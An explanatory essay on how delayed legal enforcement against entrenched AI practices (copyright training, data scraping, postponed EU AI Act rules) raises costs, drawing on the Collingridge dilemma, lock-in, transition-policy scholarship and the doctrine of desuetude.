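# The costs of delayed enforcement once AI practices become entrenched

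## What delayed enforcement means for AI

Delayed enforcement means applying a legal rule, old or new, to a practice that has already gone on openly for years. In the meantime, companies invest in the practice, customers build it into their work, and the public gets used to it. Lawyers call this reliance when people act because they expect the current legal treatment to continue. A practice is entrenched once investment, habit and dependence have made it hard to change. The usual argument against delay is that entrenchment makes enforcement more expensive and can make it seem less fair.

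Generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request, has quickly raised the problem of delayed enforcement. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments, estimates that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by February 2026.

AI companies train models on books, articles, pictures and songs copied without the owners' consent, and on personal data scraped, or automatically collected, from websites. They also release systems to the public, or sell them for uses such as hiring and policing, before rules written for those systems apply.

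### Unenforced law, disputed law and no law

People who complain that governments left AI alone for too long may have any of three situations in mind.

One form of delayed enforcement is non-enforcement, where a law covers a practice but officials leave known or likely breaches unpunished because of policy, neglect or a lack of resources. Scraping personal data comes closest to this. Scraping often violates most privacy principles, according to *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes the same case but concedes that a total ban on scraping would be undesirable and probably untenable.

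When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a round of AI cases in September 2024, its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption" from existing law. State attorneys general have since taken the same position, as PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* reported. But the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *AI and the Law* described enforcement up to then as limited, and aimed at fraud and deception committed with AI rather than at how companies build it. Officials can also deliberately delay enforcement while keeping the power to act later, which is called forbearance. Some legal systems recognise desuetude, the doctrine that a law loses its force after long and open non-enforcement.

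Fazlioglu points out in *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI* that data protection authorities were among the first and fastest regulators to apply existing law to AI.

In a second situation, the law applies to everyone, but nobody is sure what it requires of the new practice. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) defines law as uncertain when lawyers are far from a consensus on the consequences of known conduct, or when strong legal arguments support more than one answer. Training on copyrighted works clearly meets this definition. In the United States, the dispute is over fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In November 2026, the main case against OpenAI still awaited a ruling on that question.

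Rights holders sued early over the use of copyrighted material to train AI, so the delay has come from litigation rather than inaction. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By September 2026, plaintiffs had brought nearly 200 suits against AI companies, and courts had resolved very few (Walled Culture, 2026, *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs*). Meanwhile, the US government told the court that training on copyrighted material can be fair use (Katz, 2026, *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight*), and officials have no breach to punish when they think a practice is lawful.

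An author who regards the copying as plain infringement will describe the years since 2022 as non-enforcement, while a developer will describe them as an honest dispute. Nobody can say which is right without first deciding whether the copying infringed copyright.

In the remaining situation, no specific law applies until a late statute fills the gap. The European Union's AI Act is the leading example. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on "high-risk" systems by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In May 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for fields such as employment, law enforcement and border control, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. These dates come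 from the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

A single chatbot can involve all three situations. Its developer may have scraped personal data despite a privacy law that nobody enforced, counting on leniency. It may also have copied novels on a contested reading of copyright law that a court may yet endorse, and released the product when no statute required safety testing. The release broke no rule, so punishing the developer for it afterwards would violate fair notice, the requirement that people be able to know conduct is forbidden before they are punished for it.

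### How developers train a language model

The U.S. Copyright Office plainly described the process in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025).

1. Developers gather text. They scrape websites, download datasets that others compiled, use what people post on their own platforms, and buy licences. The compilers of one well-known dataset, the Pile, drew on 22 collections, among them nearly five million biomedical articles and Books3, a set of full-length books that its makers had obtained without permission.
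2. They filter and clean it. They discard poor pages and strip out debris such as "next" buttons. Sometimes the name of a work's author or owner goes too.
3. Software cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives each token a number.
4. Developers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is at first meaningless.
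5. The training program runs a passage through the network, which estimates at each point how probable every possible next token is. The program compares the estimates with the token that really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the real one becomes more probable. Given a sentence of Jane Austen's that begins "There are few people in England", it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". It repeats this across enormous quantities of text.
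6. In post-training, developers continue with a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, so that the model follows instructions.

Training seldom ends with the original model. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and other companies trained them further to make their own products, including Perplexity's Sonar and Nvidia's Nemotron. Whatever went into Llama 3 also influenced those models.

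### Why nobody can lift the data back out

A toy example from the U.S. Copyright Office helps here. Suppose a firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. Its first guess might be

Sales = 2 × Advertising + 5000

and after adjustment against past records the formula might become

Sales = 50 × Advertising + 7500.

Each past record had some influence on those two numbers. Suppose a court orders the firm to remove the record for one March. No part of the 50 comes from March alone, so there is nothing in the formula to delete. The firm has to take March out of its records and fit the formula again.

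Refitting two numbers takes a moment, but refitting billions of weights means training the model again from the start. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this as often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, although some of that pays for staff and data that a developer could use again. Researchers have proposed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from the start. Bogen and colleagues doubt that these will ever deliver full legal compliance. Even complete retraining has limits. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like him, because it generalises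 from other material.

Works used in training can still leave traces in a model. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while publishers pointed to models that reproduce passages word for word. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper offered a way to reconcile the two positions, arguing that training can leave a network with very abstract patterns or very specific ones, and that at the specific extreme the pattern is the text. When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%. It assigned each later word, given the words before it, a probability above 90%. A developer may therefore hold a recognisable copy of a work without being able to locate it in the model.

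### Four costs of waiting

The most direct cost of delay is the harm done in the meantime. The EU's postponement gives employers sixteen more months to screen applicants with high-risk systems without meeting the AI Act's specific duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. In their 2026 opinion on the proposed delay, the EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data protection bodies, acknowledged that some of the reasons for it were at least partly objective, but they were still "sincerely concerned" for fundamental rights. The size of this cost depends on how harmful the practice is, which is often uncertain. The evidence is solid for some AI risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for others it rests on modelling and laboratory studies.

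Correction also becomes more expensive with delay. A developer can remove a novel from a dataset before training at almost no cost, but removing it afterwards may require a whole new training run. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. However, developers replace their models often, and a rule that applies only to the next model may not require anyone to undo the last one. The rising cost of correction is therefore a much stronger argument about past training than about future training.

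Delay can also weaken the legal case for enforcement. A defendant may plead laches, meaning that the claimant waited unreasonably long and the delay caused harm, or estoppel, which bars someone from going back on a promise that another party relied on. Legislators sometimes limit enforcement themselves by grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from a new rule. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their makers change the design significantly. The Commission's proposal moved that cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027, and the EDPB and EDPS pointed out that more systems would be exempt as "legacy" ones. Some systems would therefore never come under the rule, rather than coming under it later.

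Lost legitimacy is harder to measure. People who relied on years of tolerance may see sudden enforcement as changing the rules halfway through, especially if officials single out one company among many that did the same. Long tolerance can also look unfair to those who kept to the rules. Researchers at Cornell trained an image generator, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million openly licensed pictures and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a far larger dataset. If courts or legislators end up excusing unlicensed copying, developers who avoided it will have given up data for no legal benefit.

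Acting early also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who move too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models, the class that includes language models, during the negotiations. If the EU had legislated faster, the Act would have lacked that chapter. Enforcing the high-risk rules promptly in August 2026 would not have been simple either, because the standards that let companies demonstrate compliance did not yet exist.

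### Who relies on the practice, and who bears the harm

Developers have spent the most money that they could not recover if the practice stopped. They also had lawyers and knew the legal risk better than anyone. Investors who put money in after 2023 did so when the lawsuits were already public. Business customers build on models whose training they did not control, as Perplexity did with Llama 3. Ordinary users, who rely on the systems for work and study, usually know least about where the data came from. A judge might well have more sympathy for a student's reliance on a model than for a developer's, but an order to withdraw the model would affect both.

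The harm falls mostly on a different set of people. Writers, musicians and publishers say they lose licensing income and must compete with products made from their own work. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). People whose posts and photographs were scraped have seldom had a practical way to find out. Officials or employers may base decisions about job applicants, migrants and criminal suspects on high-risk systems that those people did not choose to use.

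The two groups overlap. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but also uses language models in its own journalism, as the US Justice Department pointed out in the filing that Walled Culture quoted. The department also argued that licence fees would leave model-building to the largest technology companies, hurting small publishers and small developers. Others, including the actor Cate Blanchett, dispute this in one of the 56 outside briefs in the OpenAI case, arguing that training licences are workable. Writers are split too. The Authors Guild is a plaintiff, while the Authors Alliance, which also represents authors, filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft, as did the American Library Association, Hendrix noted.

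## Why a practice becomes harder to change as it grows

While a regulator waits, more people come to rely on a practice, and the people it harms gain nothing from the delay. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote the best-known account of this problem, which others now call the Collingridge dilemma or the dilemma of control, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's argument step by step. To prevent harm from a technology, people need to know that it is harmful and be able to change it. In the early years change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, control has, in Collingridge's words, "become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used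 cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but so many other technologies have grown up around the car that changing it means changing them too.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. That same growth entrenches the technology, so a regulator cannot escape the dilemma just by waiting for the evidence.

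Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to forecast better, and advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to fix. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features he treated as warnings: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition made change harder, because rivals try to perfect the technology they already share instead of exploring others.

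Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that in its early days nobody can tell how much to spend on this. He also doubts that people are ever as ignorant of a new technology's consequences as Collingridge supposed. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Most technologies fall somewhere between these two cases.

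Some AI harms were easier to foresee than others. Nobody in 2022 could have confidently predicted how chatbots would affect schools or elections. But copying books without consent and collecting personal data without permission were familiar practices, and writers were suing within a year. Collingridge's dilemma explains late responses to the unfamiliar harms much better than late responses to the familiar ones.

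### Increasing returns and policy feedback

Collingridge argued that technologies become entrenched as they come to depend on one another. Genus and Stirling connect his account with "lock-in", an idea that the economist W. Brian Arthur developed in 1989. Arthur attributed lock-in to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive to new users as more people adopt it. This happens because suppliers get better at making it, users learn from each other, and other companies build compatible products.

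A simplified version of Arthur's model shows how this leads to lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who arrives later. The first arrivals follow their tastes. But if chance gives A a lead of more than eight users, even someone who prefers B will choose A, because the lead is worth more than the difference of 4 in taste. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. B may lose even if it would have improved faster with wide use.

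The tax needed to reverse the outcome grows with the lead. Before A's lead reaches eight users, a government would need no tax. To bring B's natural supporters back after that, it would have to tax A by more than 6 when A is 20 users ahead, and by more than 46 when A is 100 ahead.

A business can depend on a practice without depending on any one supplier. If it can easily switch between two language models, it is not tied to either developer. But if both developers trained on unlicensed books, it depends on unlicensed training whichever model it uses.

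In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson described a political version of this process, known as policy feedback. A policy creates beneficiaries, who organise to defend it. People plan their lives around it, and officials learn to run it. The policy therefore changes the politics that later determine whether it survives. State pensions are the standard example. In many countries today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government replaced that system with individual savings accounts, one generation would have to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. The older the system, the more people have paid in and expect a pension in return.

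Pierson was writing about programmes that governments had enacted. Non-enforcement can have similar effects because it also gives people something to lose. However, the people who benefit from it usually have only political support, not a legal entitlement like a pensioner's.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how rising costs can change a regulator's decision. Suppose a company's practice does harm worth 10 every year. Economists value future sums at less than present ones, and at a discount rate of 5%, harm of 10 a year continuing forever is equivalent to a loss of 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 today. Stopping the practice now would cost the company 20, and each year of delay adds 15 because the company has more products to rebuild and more customers to move. After 12 years, stopping would cost 200, as much as the harm it would prevent, so a regulator comparing only these two amounts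 would no longer see a net benefit in acting.

If the regulator enforces the law in year *t*, it prevents all later harm, which is worth 200 whatever the year. The company pays 20 + 15*t*, so a regulator that counts this cost gains 180 − 15*t*.

| Year of enforcement | Harm prevented | Cost of compliance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 8 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
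| 12 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 16 | 200 | 260 | −60 |

After year 12 the regulator no longer gains by enforcing, although the practice is as harmful as it was at the start. A regulator who ignored the company's costs would enforce in any year.

The company's sunk costs play no part in this. If it had spent 500 building the product, that money would be gone whether or not the regulator acted. The 15 a year is the extra cost of changing course, which the company can still avoid. Companies often present the two costs as one total, and a regulator who accepts it will give up much too early.

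The cost of compliance also need not keep rising. If the company replaces its product in year 10 anyway, complying at that point might again cost about 20. A new competitor that starts in year 13 can comply for 20 from the outset, so the regulator still gains 180 by enforcing against it. The competitor would then bear a cost that the older company avoided by starting earlier.

Now suppose the company knows the regulator will need eight years to act. If the company grows at its normal pace, compliance will cost it 140 in year 8, and the regulator will enforce. If it grows twice as fast, adding 30 to the cost each year, compliance will cost 260 in year 8 and the regulator will not enforce. The company therefore has a reason to grow quickly even if doing so loses money. But if the regulator enforces anyway, the company will have to pay 260 instead of 140.

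### Growing too big to ban

Some companies have made this gamble openly. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title as a name for building a business whose plan depends heavily on getting the law changed. Its examples include Airbnb, Tesla, and Uber.

Such a company starts trading before asking permission. Its technology is often new, so it can argue that the officials who wrote the rules never had its business in mind. Then it grows as fast as it can. The 2016 draft of the article quotes the investor Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, who expected Airbnb to become a global business before governments had finished debating, passing and enforcing new rules. Fantasy sports sites such as FanDuel and DraftKings paid out much of their revenue as prizes and spent millions on television advertising. When New York's attorney general concluded that the sites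 were breaking the law, DraftKings replied that it had over half a million customers in the state.

A company can also organize its customers to oppose new rules. When San Francisco voted on a proposal to limit short-term rentals, Airbnb spent $8.4 million opposing it. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors, and the proposal failed. Companies also use ordinary lobbying.

Pollman and Barry observe that if a regulator credibly commits to not enforcing a law, that is "functionally just as good" for a company as amending it. Non-enforcement can therefore be a company's goal as well as the condition that lets it grow.

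Pollman and Barry do not treat every company's effort to change the law as abuse. Some laws give large benefits to a small, organised group and spread the cost so thinly over everyone else that few people have much reason to oppose them. Many US states, for example, protected car dealers by forbidding manufacturers to sell directly to the public. The big manufacturers had failed for decades to get rid of these laws before Tesla began winning exceptions. But companies pursue the rules that suit them, which may not suit the public.

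The tactic of growing too big to ban works best against state and local laws, and in politics rather than in court. Most of the evidence comes from famous companies, and the ones that authorities shut down early are easier to forget, so the cases probably overstate how often the tactic succeeds. Popularity should help an AI developer more with legislators and data protection authorities than with the authors and publishers suing it, who do not need votes. Rapid growth does not prove that a developer planned to become too big to ban. As Pollman and Barry acknowledge, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is breaking the law deliberately.

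### Should the law spare people who invested under the old rules?

The regulator in the worked example stops enforcing because it counts the company's costs. Scholars of legal transitions study whether it should count them and, more generally, how to treat people who invested before a rule changed. A government can compensate these people, phase the rule in, exempt them by grandfathering, or do nothing for them.

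The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1986 against giving relief to people who lose when the law changes. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) restates his case. It first argues that justifying relief by people's reliance on the old law is circular. Whether people can reasonably expect relief depends on whether governments give it, so their expectations cannot show which policy is best.

He then compares legal change to flooding. If the government compensates everyone whose house is flooded, people will build too much on flood plains because they don't bear the losses. In the same way, companies that expect relief from new rules will invest too much in practices that lawmakers are likely to restrict. People who dislike risk can insure against it or spread their investments. Many rules fall mainly on large companies, whose shareholders have usually spread their investments already.

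Kaplow's argument assumes that the new rule is a good one, since relief from a bad rule may be beneficial, and that everyone knows in advance how the government will treat existing investments. If a government keeps granting relief after promising none, people will eventually expect it. In the worked example, the regulator who spares the company in year 16 makes a sensible decision about that company but gives the next one a reason to grow quickly. If companies believed that the regulator would enforce the rule regardless of the consequences, growing faster would only increase their cost of complying.

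Shavell (2008) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that exempting existing practices from new rules is sometimes efficient. In his example, a company has already bought a safety device that leaves a 7% risk of an accident. New information shows that an accident would do $700,000 of damage. A better device costs $20,000 and would reduce the risk to 5%. Replacing the old device would prevent expected harm of only 2% × $700,000 = $14,000, so the company should keep it. A company that has no device yet should still buy the better one.

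The answer changes if the harm is large enough. Suppose an accident would do $900,000 of damage, and a device suited to this greater danger costs $22,000 and reduces the risk from 7% to 4%. Replacing the old device would then prevent $27,000 in expected harm, which is more than the new one costs, so the existing company should switch as well.

Shavell thinks that Kaplow's conclusion holds only under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes. Such a company will work out whether a new device is worth buying, so it needs no exemption. Under a fixed standard, the regulator has to make that decision for the company. Shavell also finds that when precautions last, the first standard should be stricter than the expected harm alone would justify, because companies will often keep what they first install. So even someone who favours exemptions later has a reason to demand a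 lot early.

Shavell's main argument for exemption protects companies that already took some precaution, because their old device prevents some harm and a new one adds little. The owner of a factory that never had a smoke filter cannot make this argument, since the first filter would provide the whole benefit. That owner can still point to the cost of fitting a filter into a finished building, which Shavell accepts as a possible ground for exemption, but this ground weakens whenever the owner rebuilds. In the $900,000 case, an extra $8,000 of fitting costs would mean the change was not worth making. If a planned renovation reduced that to $1,000, the company should comply. Shavell criticises the exemption of old American power plants partly because owners could modify them heavily and stay exempt.

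A developer that trained a model on unlicensed books is closer to the factory without a filter. On Shavell's reasoning, the cost of retraining could justify exempting its existing model, but only for a short time. That cost would not justify exempting its next model.

In a later article, *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell also questions Kaplow's reliance on insurance. A change in the law affects many policyholders at once, so insurers largely do not cover it. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat milder than they would otherwise be. This argument applies more strongly to small firms that have built their business on someone else's model than to the developer, whose investors can spread their risk by holding shares in many companies.

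### When waiting is the better choice

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows how harmful the practice is. Suppose instead that the practice does either 10 a year in harm or none, and that the regulator will learn which from evidence in year 3.

If the regulator acts at once, compliance costs 20 whether or not the practice is harmful. If it waits and the practice is harmless, nobody pays anything. If it waits and the practice is harmful, the result is three years of harm, worth about 27 today, and a compliance cost of 65, worth about 56 today. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 83 multiplied by the chance of harm, which is less than 20 only if that chance is below about 24%.

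If a regulator could never revisit its decision, its expected loss from not acting would be 200 times the chance of harm, and it should act if that chance was above 10%. So the prospect of learning something justifies more patience, though how much depends on the other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Wait if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Compliance always costs 20 | 45% |
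| Evidence arrives in year 6 | 15% |
| Compliance cost rises by 30 a year | 16% |
| An early rule costs a further 5 a year if the practice is harmless, and nobody repeals it | 65% |
| The same early rule expires in year 3 if the practice proves harmless | 35% |

Entrenchment accounts for the difference between 45% and 24%. A regulator should be less willing to wait for evidence when a company is growing fast.

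The strongest case for patience is that early rules can themselves become entrenched. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that premature regulation may lock in early designs, stifle experimentation and protect established companies. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and the largest companies are best placed to influence that guess. Revising rules is slow and legally risky, so agencies often leave outdated ones in place. Automatic expiry dates reduce this danger, though legislators can still renew a bad rule.

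Dickinson argues against new laws written for particular technologies. He wants courts to keep applying general law, such as the rules on fraud and injury, to AI. His argument therefore supports waiting to pass an AI statute, but gives little support to officials who leave breaches of existing law unpunished.

Regulators may also be able to get evidence before a practice spreads. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, recommend the "regulatory sandboxes" in the EU's AI Act, in which developers test systems under official supervision before release. Authorities can halt a test if serious problems appear. A regulator could then learn while compliance was still cheap, which would move it towards the 45% row. But a small test will miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, which are the harms that worried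 Collingridge.

### Lawbreaking as an experiment

Kang (2024), in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, defends companies that go ahead without permission because they give the public something to judge. Many old rules protect established businesses, and few voters know about these rules. If a new company had to ask first, regulators might refuse before anyone had tried the service. Once people have used it, politicians have to decide whether the old rule still makes sense and pay attention to public opinion. Kang calls the result a "quasi-referendum".

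The public does not always side with the company. The electric scooter companies Bird and Lime reached 125 cities and more than 10 million rides within a year. But their scooters cluttered the pavements, and when the companies switched off the service in Santa Monica and urged users to protest, the tactic failed. Airbnb organised clubs of supporters in more than 200 cities, but New Yorkers later complained that short lets raised rents and brought noisy visitors, and the city began strictly enforcing its restrictions. These reversals are evidence that large businesses can still be regulated. They also show that late enforcement can be more democratic than early enforcement, because voters by then know what they are choosing.

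Kang accepts that the argument applies to regulation by elected governments but not to lawsuits by private parties. He also does not present the companies as underdogs, since they have wealthy backers and lobbyists.

Another difficulty is that such a referendum works only when people can see the harm. Anyone could see a scooter blocking the pavement, but a novelist usually cannot tell whether a developer copied her book, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. By using a chatbot for years, voters will learn a lot about how useful it is but almost nothing about where its training data came from. Low introductory prices also distort the result, because people are judging a service on terms that may not last.

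### Regulatory debt

Delay can make the government's own work harder. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) takes the term "debt" from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to borrowing. A shortcut lets a team release a product sooner, but each later feature takes longer to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

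By one account, regulatory debt builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. The United States never properly regulated data brokers, social media, cloud computing or app stores. AI developers now get their data and computing power from those markets and reach their customers through them. A law aimed only at a few leading AI companies would leave the older problems in place.

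Ramzanali and Lenhart give an example of a shortcut from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. That summer Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and several other technology executives praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it is based on nearly a century of securities law and answers to a government agency. They want Congress to create an expert agency for technology, with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection.

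The comparison with debt explains why a late law can be difficult to write even if no company has become too big to ban. But Ramzanali and Lenhart do not measure the debt or show how fast it grows, and Cunningham originally argued that some borrowing is sensible. Dickinson shares their dislike of improvised rules but draws the opposite conclusion, because he believes general law already provides the foundation and they believe nobody has built it. Who is right probably depends on the problem. Courts can apply ordinary fraud law to a company that lies about its AI product, but no general rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

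## Can long tolerance cancel a law?

Delay can make a law harder to enforce without changing what it requires. Under the doctrine of desuetude, judges treat a law as no longer in force after long and open neglect. If that doctrine covered AI training, a developer would not have to win the argument about fair use once copyright law had gone unenforced for long enough.

According to Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, Roman lawyers accepted that custom could cancel a law. The jurist Julian wrote that the people could repeal a statute by tacit consent as well as by a vote. Romans believed that custom could make law, so it seemed natural that it could also unmake it. But a lack of prosecutions was not enough, since it might only mean that nobody had broken the statute or that the emperor had been lenient to a few deserving offenders. People had to have ignored the statute so widely,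 and for so long, that ignoring it had become the custom.

Scottish judges took a similar view of the statutes that Scotland's parliament passed before the union with England. In 1931 Lord Mackay required more than a very considerable period of neglect. The community also had to have adopted a contrary practice so settled that it amounted to a counter-law.

English judges also once leaned toward desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse. Henry VII filled his treasury by prosecuting people under forgotten statutes, and a court later convicted the magistrates who had helped him. Modern English judges unanimously reject desuetude. Johnson links this rejection to the legal philosopher John Austin, who defined a law as a command. On that view, a law stands until someone withdraws it, however many people disobey.

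American courts also hesitated before rejecting the doctrine of desuetude. In 1840 Iowa's supreme court refused to apply a statute, about thirty years old, that forbade people to settle on public land. Settlers had ignored it from the start, and applying it would have put many of them at risk of prison. But within a few decades, the state courts that had accepted desuetude changed their minds. Philadelphia fireworks sellers were surprised to face punishment under a 163-year-old statute that a published digest of the state's laws had described as obsolete. In *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited*, Chivers (1992) explains that American judges normally set a statute aside only if it violates the constitution, and they have not regarded disuse as a constitutional matter.

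### The West Virginia test

West Virginia is the only American state whose courts accept desuetude, the lapse of a law through long disuse, as a defence to a criminal charge. The leading case began when the manager of an oil company embezzled nearly $400,000. The owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, offered the manager a choice between a strict repayment plan and prosecution. The state bar's ethics committee wanted the court to reprimand Printz. A 1923 statute made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting, so the judges had to decide whether that statute was still in force.

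Justice Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*, held that a criminal statute may lapse if it meets three conditions:

1. It forbids only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*), rather than wrong in themselves (*malum in se*).
2. People have broken it openly, notoriously and pervasively for a long period.
3. Officials have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

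The test needs the first condition because of crimes like murder. If nobody had prosecuted an axe murderer for fifty years, everyone would still know that axe murder was wrong. But many people would think it reasonable to tell an embezzler that they won't go to the police if he returns their money. The last reported prosecution under the 1923 statute was in 1938, and the court found no successful American prosecution for this kind of bargain in the previous twenty years. The court therefore declared the statute void, but only where it stopped victims from seeking their own money back. Demanding more than that remained a crime, and the legislature could revive the voided part by passing it again.

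The decision rests on fair notice. Neely compared a dead law to one too vague for anyone to tell what it forbids, since a person charged under either has had no real warning. He added that a lawyer like Printz would surely not have left such an obvious paper trail if he had thought he was doing wrong.

### The case for reviving the doctrine

Johnson explains why several well-known scholars wanted other American courts to take a similar approach. In 1961 Alexander Bickel pointed out that nobody campaigns to repeal a law that officials never enforce. If a prosecutor suddenly revives it, the executive is in effect making law without current public support. Bickel wanted courts to dismiss such cases, so that the legislature would have to decide whether it still wanted the ban.

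Guido Calabresi went further in 1982, arguing that judges should be able to send back to the legislature any statute that no longer fitted the rest of the law, whether or not anyone enforced it. William Stuntz argued that legislators win credit for creating crimes and prosecutors gain from having more charges to choose from, so both have reason to let the list of crimes grow. In Illinois the number of offences rose from 131 in the nineteenth century to 421 by about 2000.

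A law that everyone breaks also lets officials choose whom to punish. In the 1990s an Idaho prosecutor charged eight pregnant schoolgirls and their boyfriends with fornication. In 2018 a New Jersey police officer stopped a Black cyclist under a century-old law requiring bicycle bells.

Cass Sunstein found traces of desuetude in *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Texas ban on gay sex. He argued that a state may not prosecute consensual sexual conduct under a law that has lost public moral support. Johnson calls this argument clever but notes that the Court never adopted this reasoning.

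The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued more generally in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a legal system requires, among other things, that officials apply the rules as written. If officials tolerate for decades what a statute forbids, citizens can no longer use the statute as a guide. This explains why sudden enforcement seems unfair, but it does not settle the remedy. Legislators could bring the law and practice back into agreement by repealing the statute, but officials could also do so by enforcing it consistently, with proper warning.

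These arguments are strongest for old moral offences that hardly anyone still considers wrong, and much weaker where many people still want the law and suffer when others break it.

### Repeal by neglect

The main objection is that officials could repeal any law they disliked by ignoring it. Neglect is also poor evidence of what the public wants. The legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whom Price quotes in the article discussed below, observes that a law may go unenforced because officials are short of money, nobody is breaking it, or violations are hard to prove.

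A case against a Washington restaurant shows the harm that could follow if unenforced laws lapsed too easily. Prosecutors used two laws from the years after the Civil War, which nobody had enforced for more than 75 years, to charge the restaurant with refusing to serve Black customers. One appeal judge thought the laws had lapsed, but in 1953 the Supreme Court held that they were still valid. Had it decided otherwise, decades of official indifference would have made the discrimination legal. The West Virginia test would have prevented this only if the judges considered racial discrimination wrong in itself, and judges in a segregated city might not have.

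Courts can also misjudge whether a state has stopped enforcing a law for good. In 1961 the Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, partly because the state had enforced it only once in about 75 years. Connecticut then prosecuted people under it, and in 1965 the Court struck the ban down for violating a right to privacy.

### When officials promise not to enforce

The question is harder when officials announce that they will not enforce a law against some people. *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (Price, 2017) uses marijuana as a central example. Selling or possessing it is a federal crime, but many states have legalised it. In 2009 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to focus on people who clearly complied with state medical marijuana laws. In 2011 it warned that large growers could still face charges. In 2013, after Colorado and Washington legalised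 recreational use, it extended its leniency to states with strong regulation.

Each memorandum included a disclaimer that it guaranteed nothing. Investors went ahead anyway, and marijuana soon became a business worth at least $700 million a year in Colorado alone. Many small sellers probably never read the disclaimers, or took them for legal formalities. People often plan around leniency even without a promise, as the political scientist Alisha Holland found in her fieldwork in Latin American cities.

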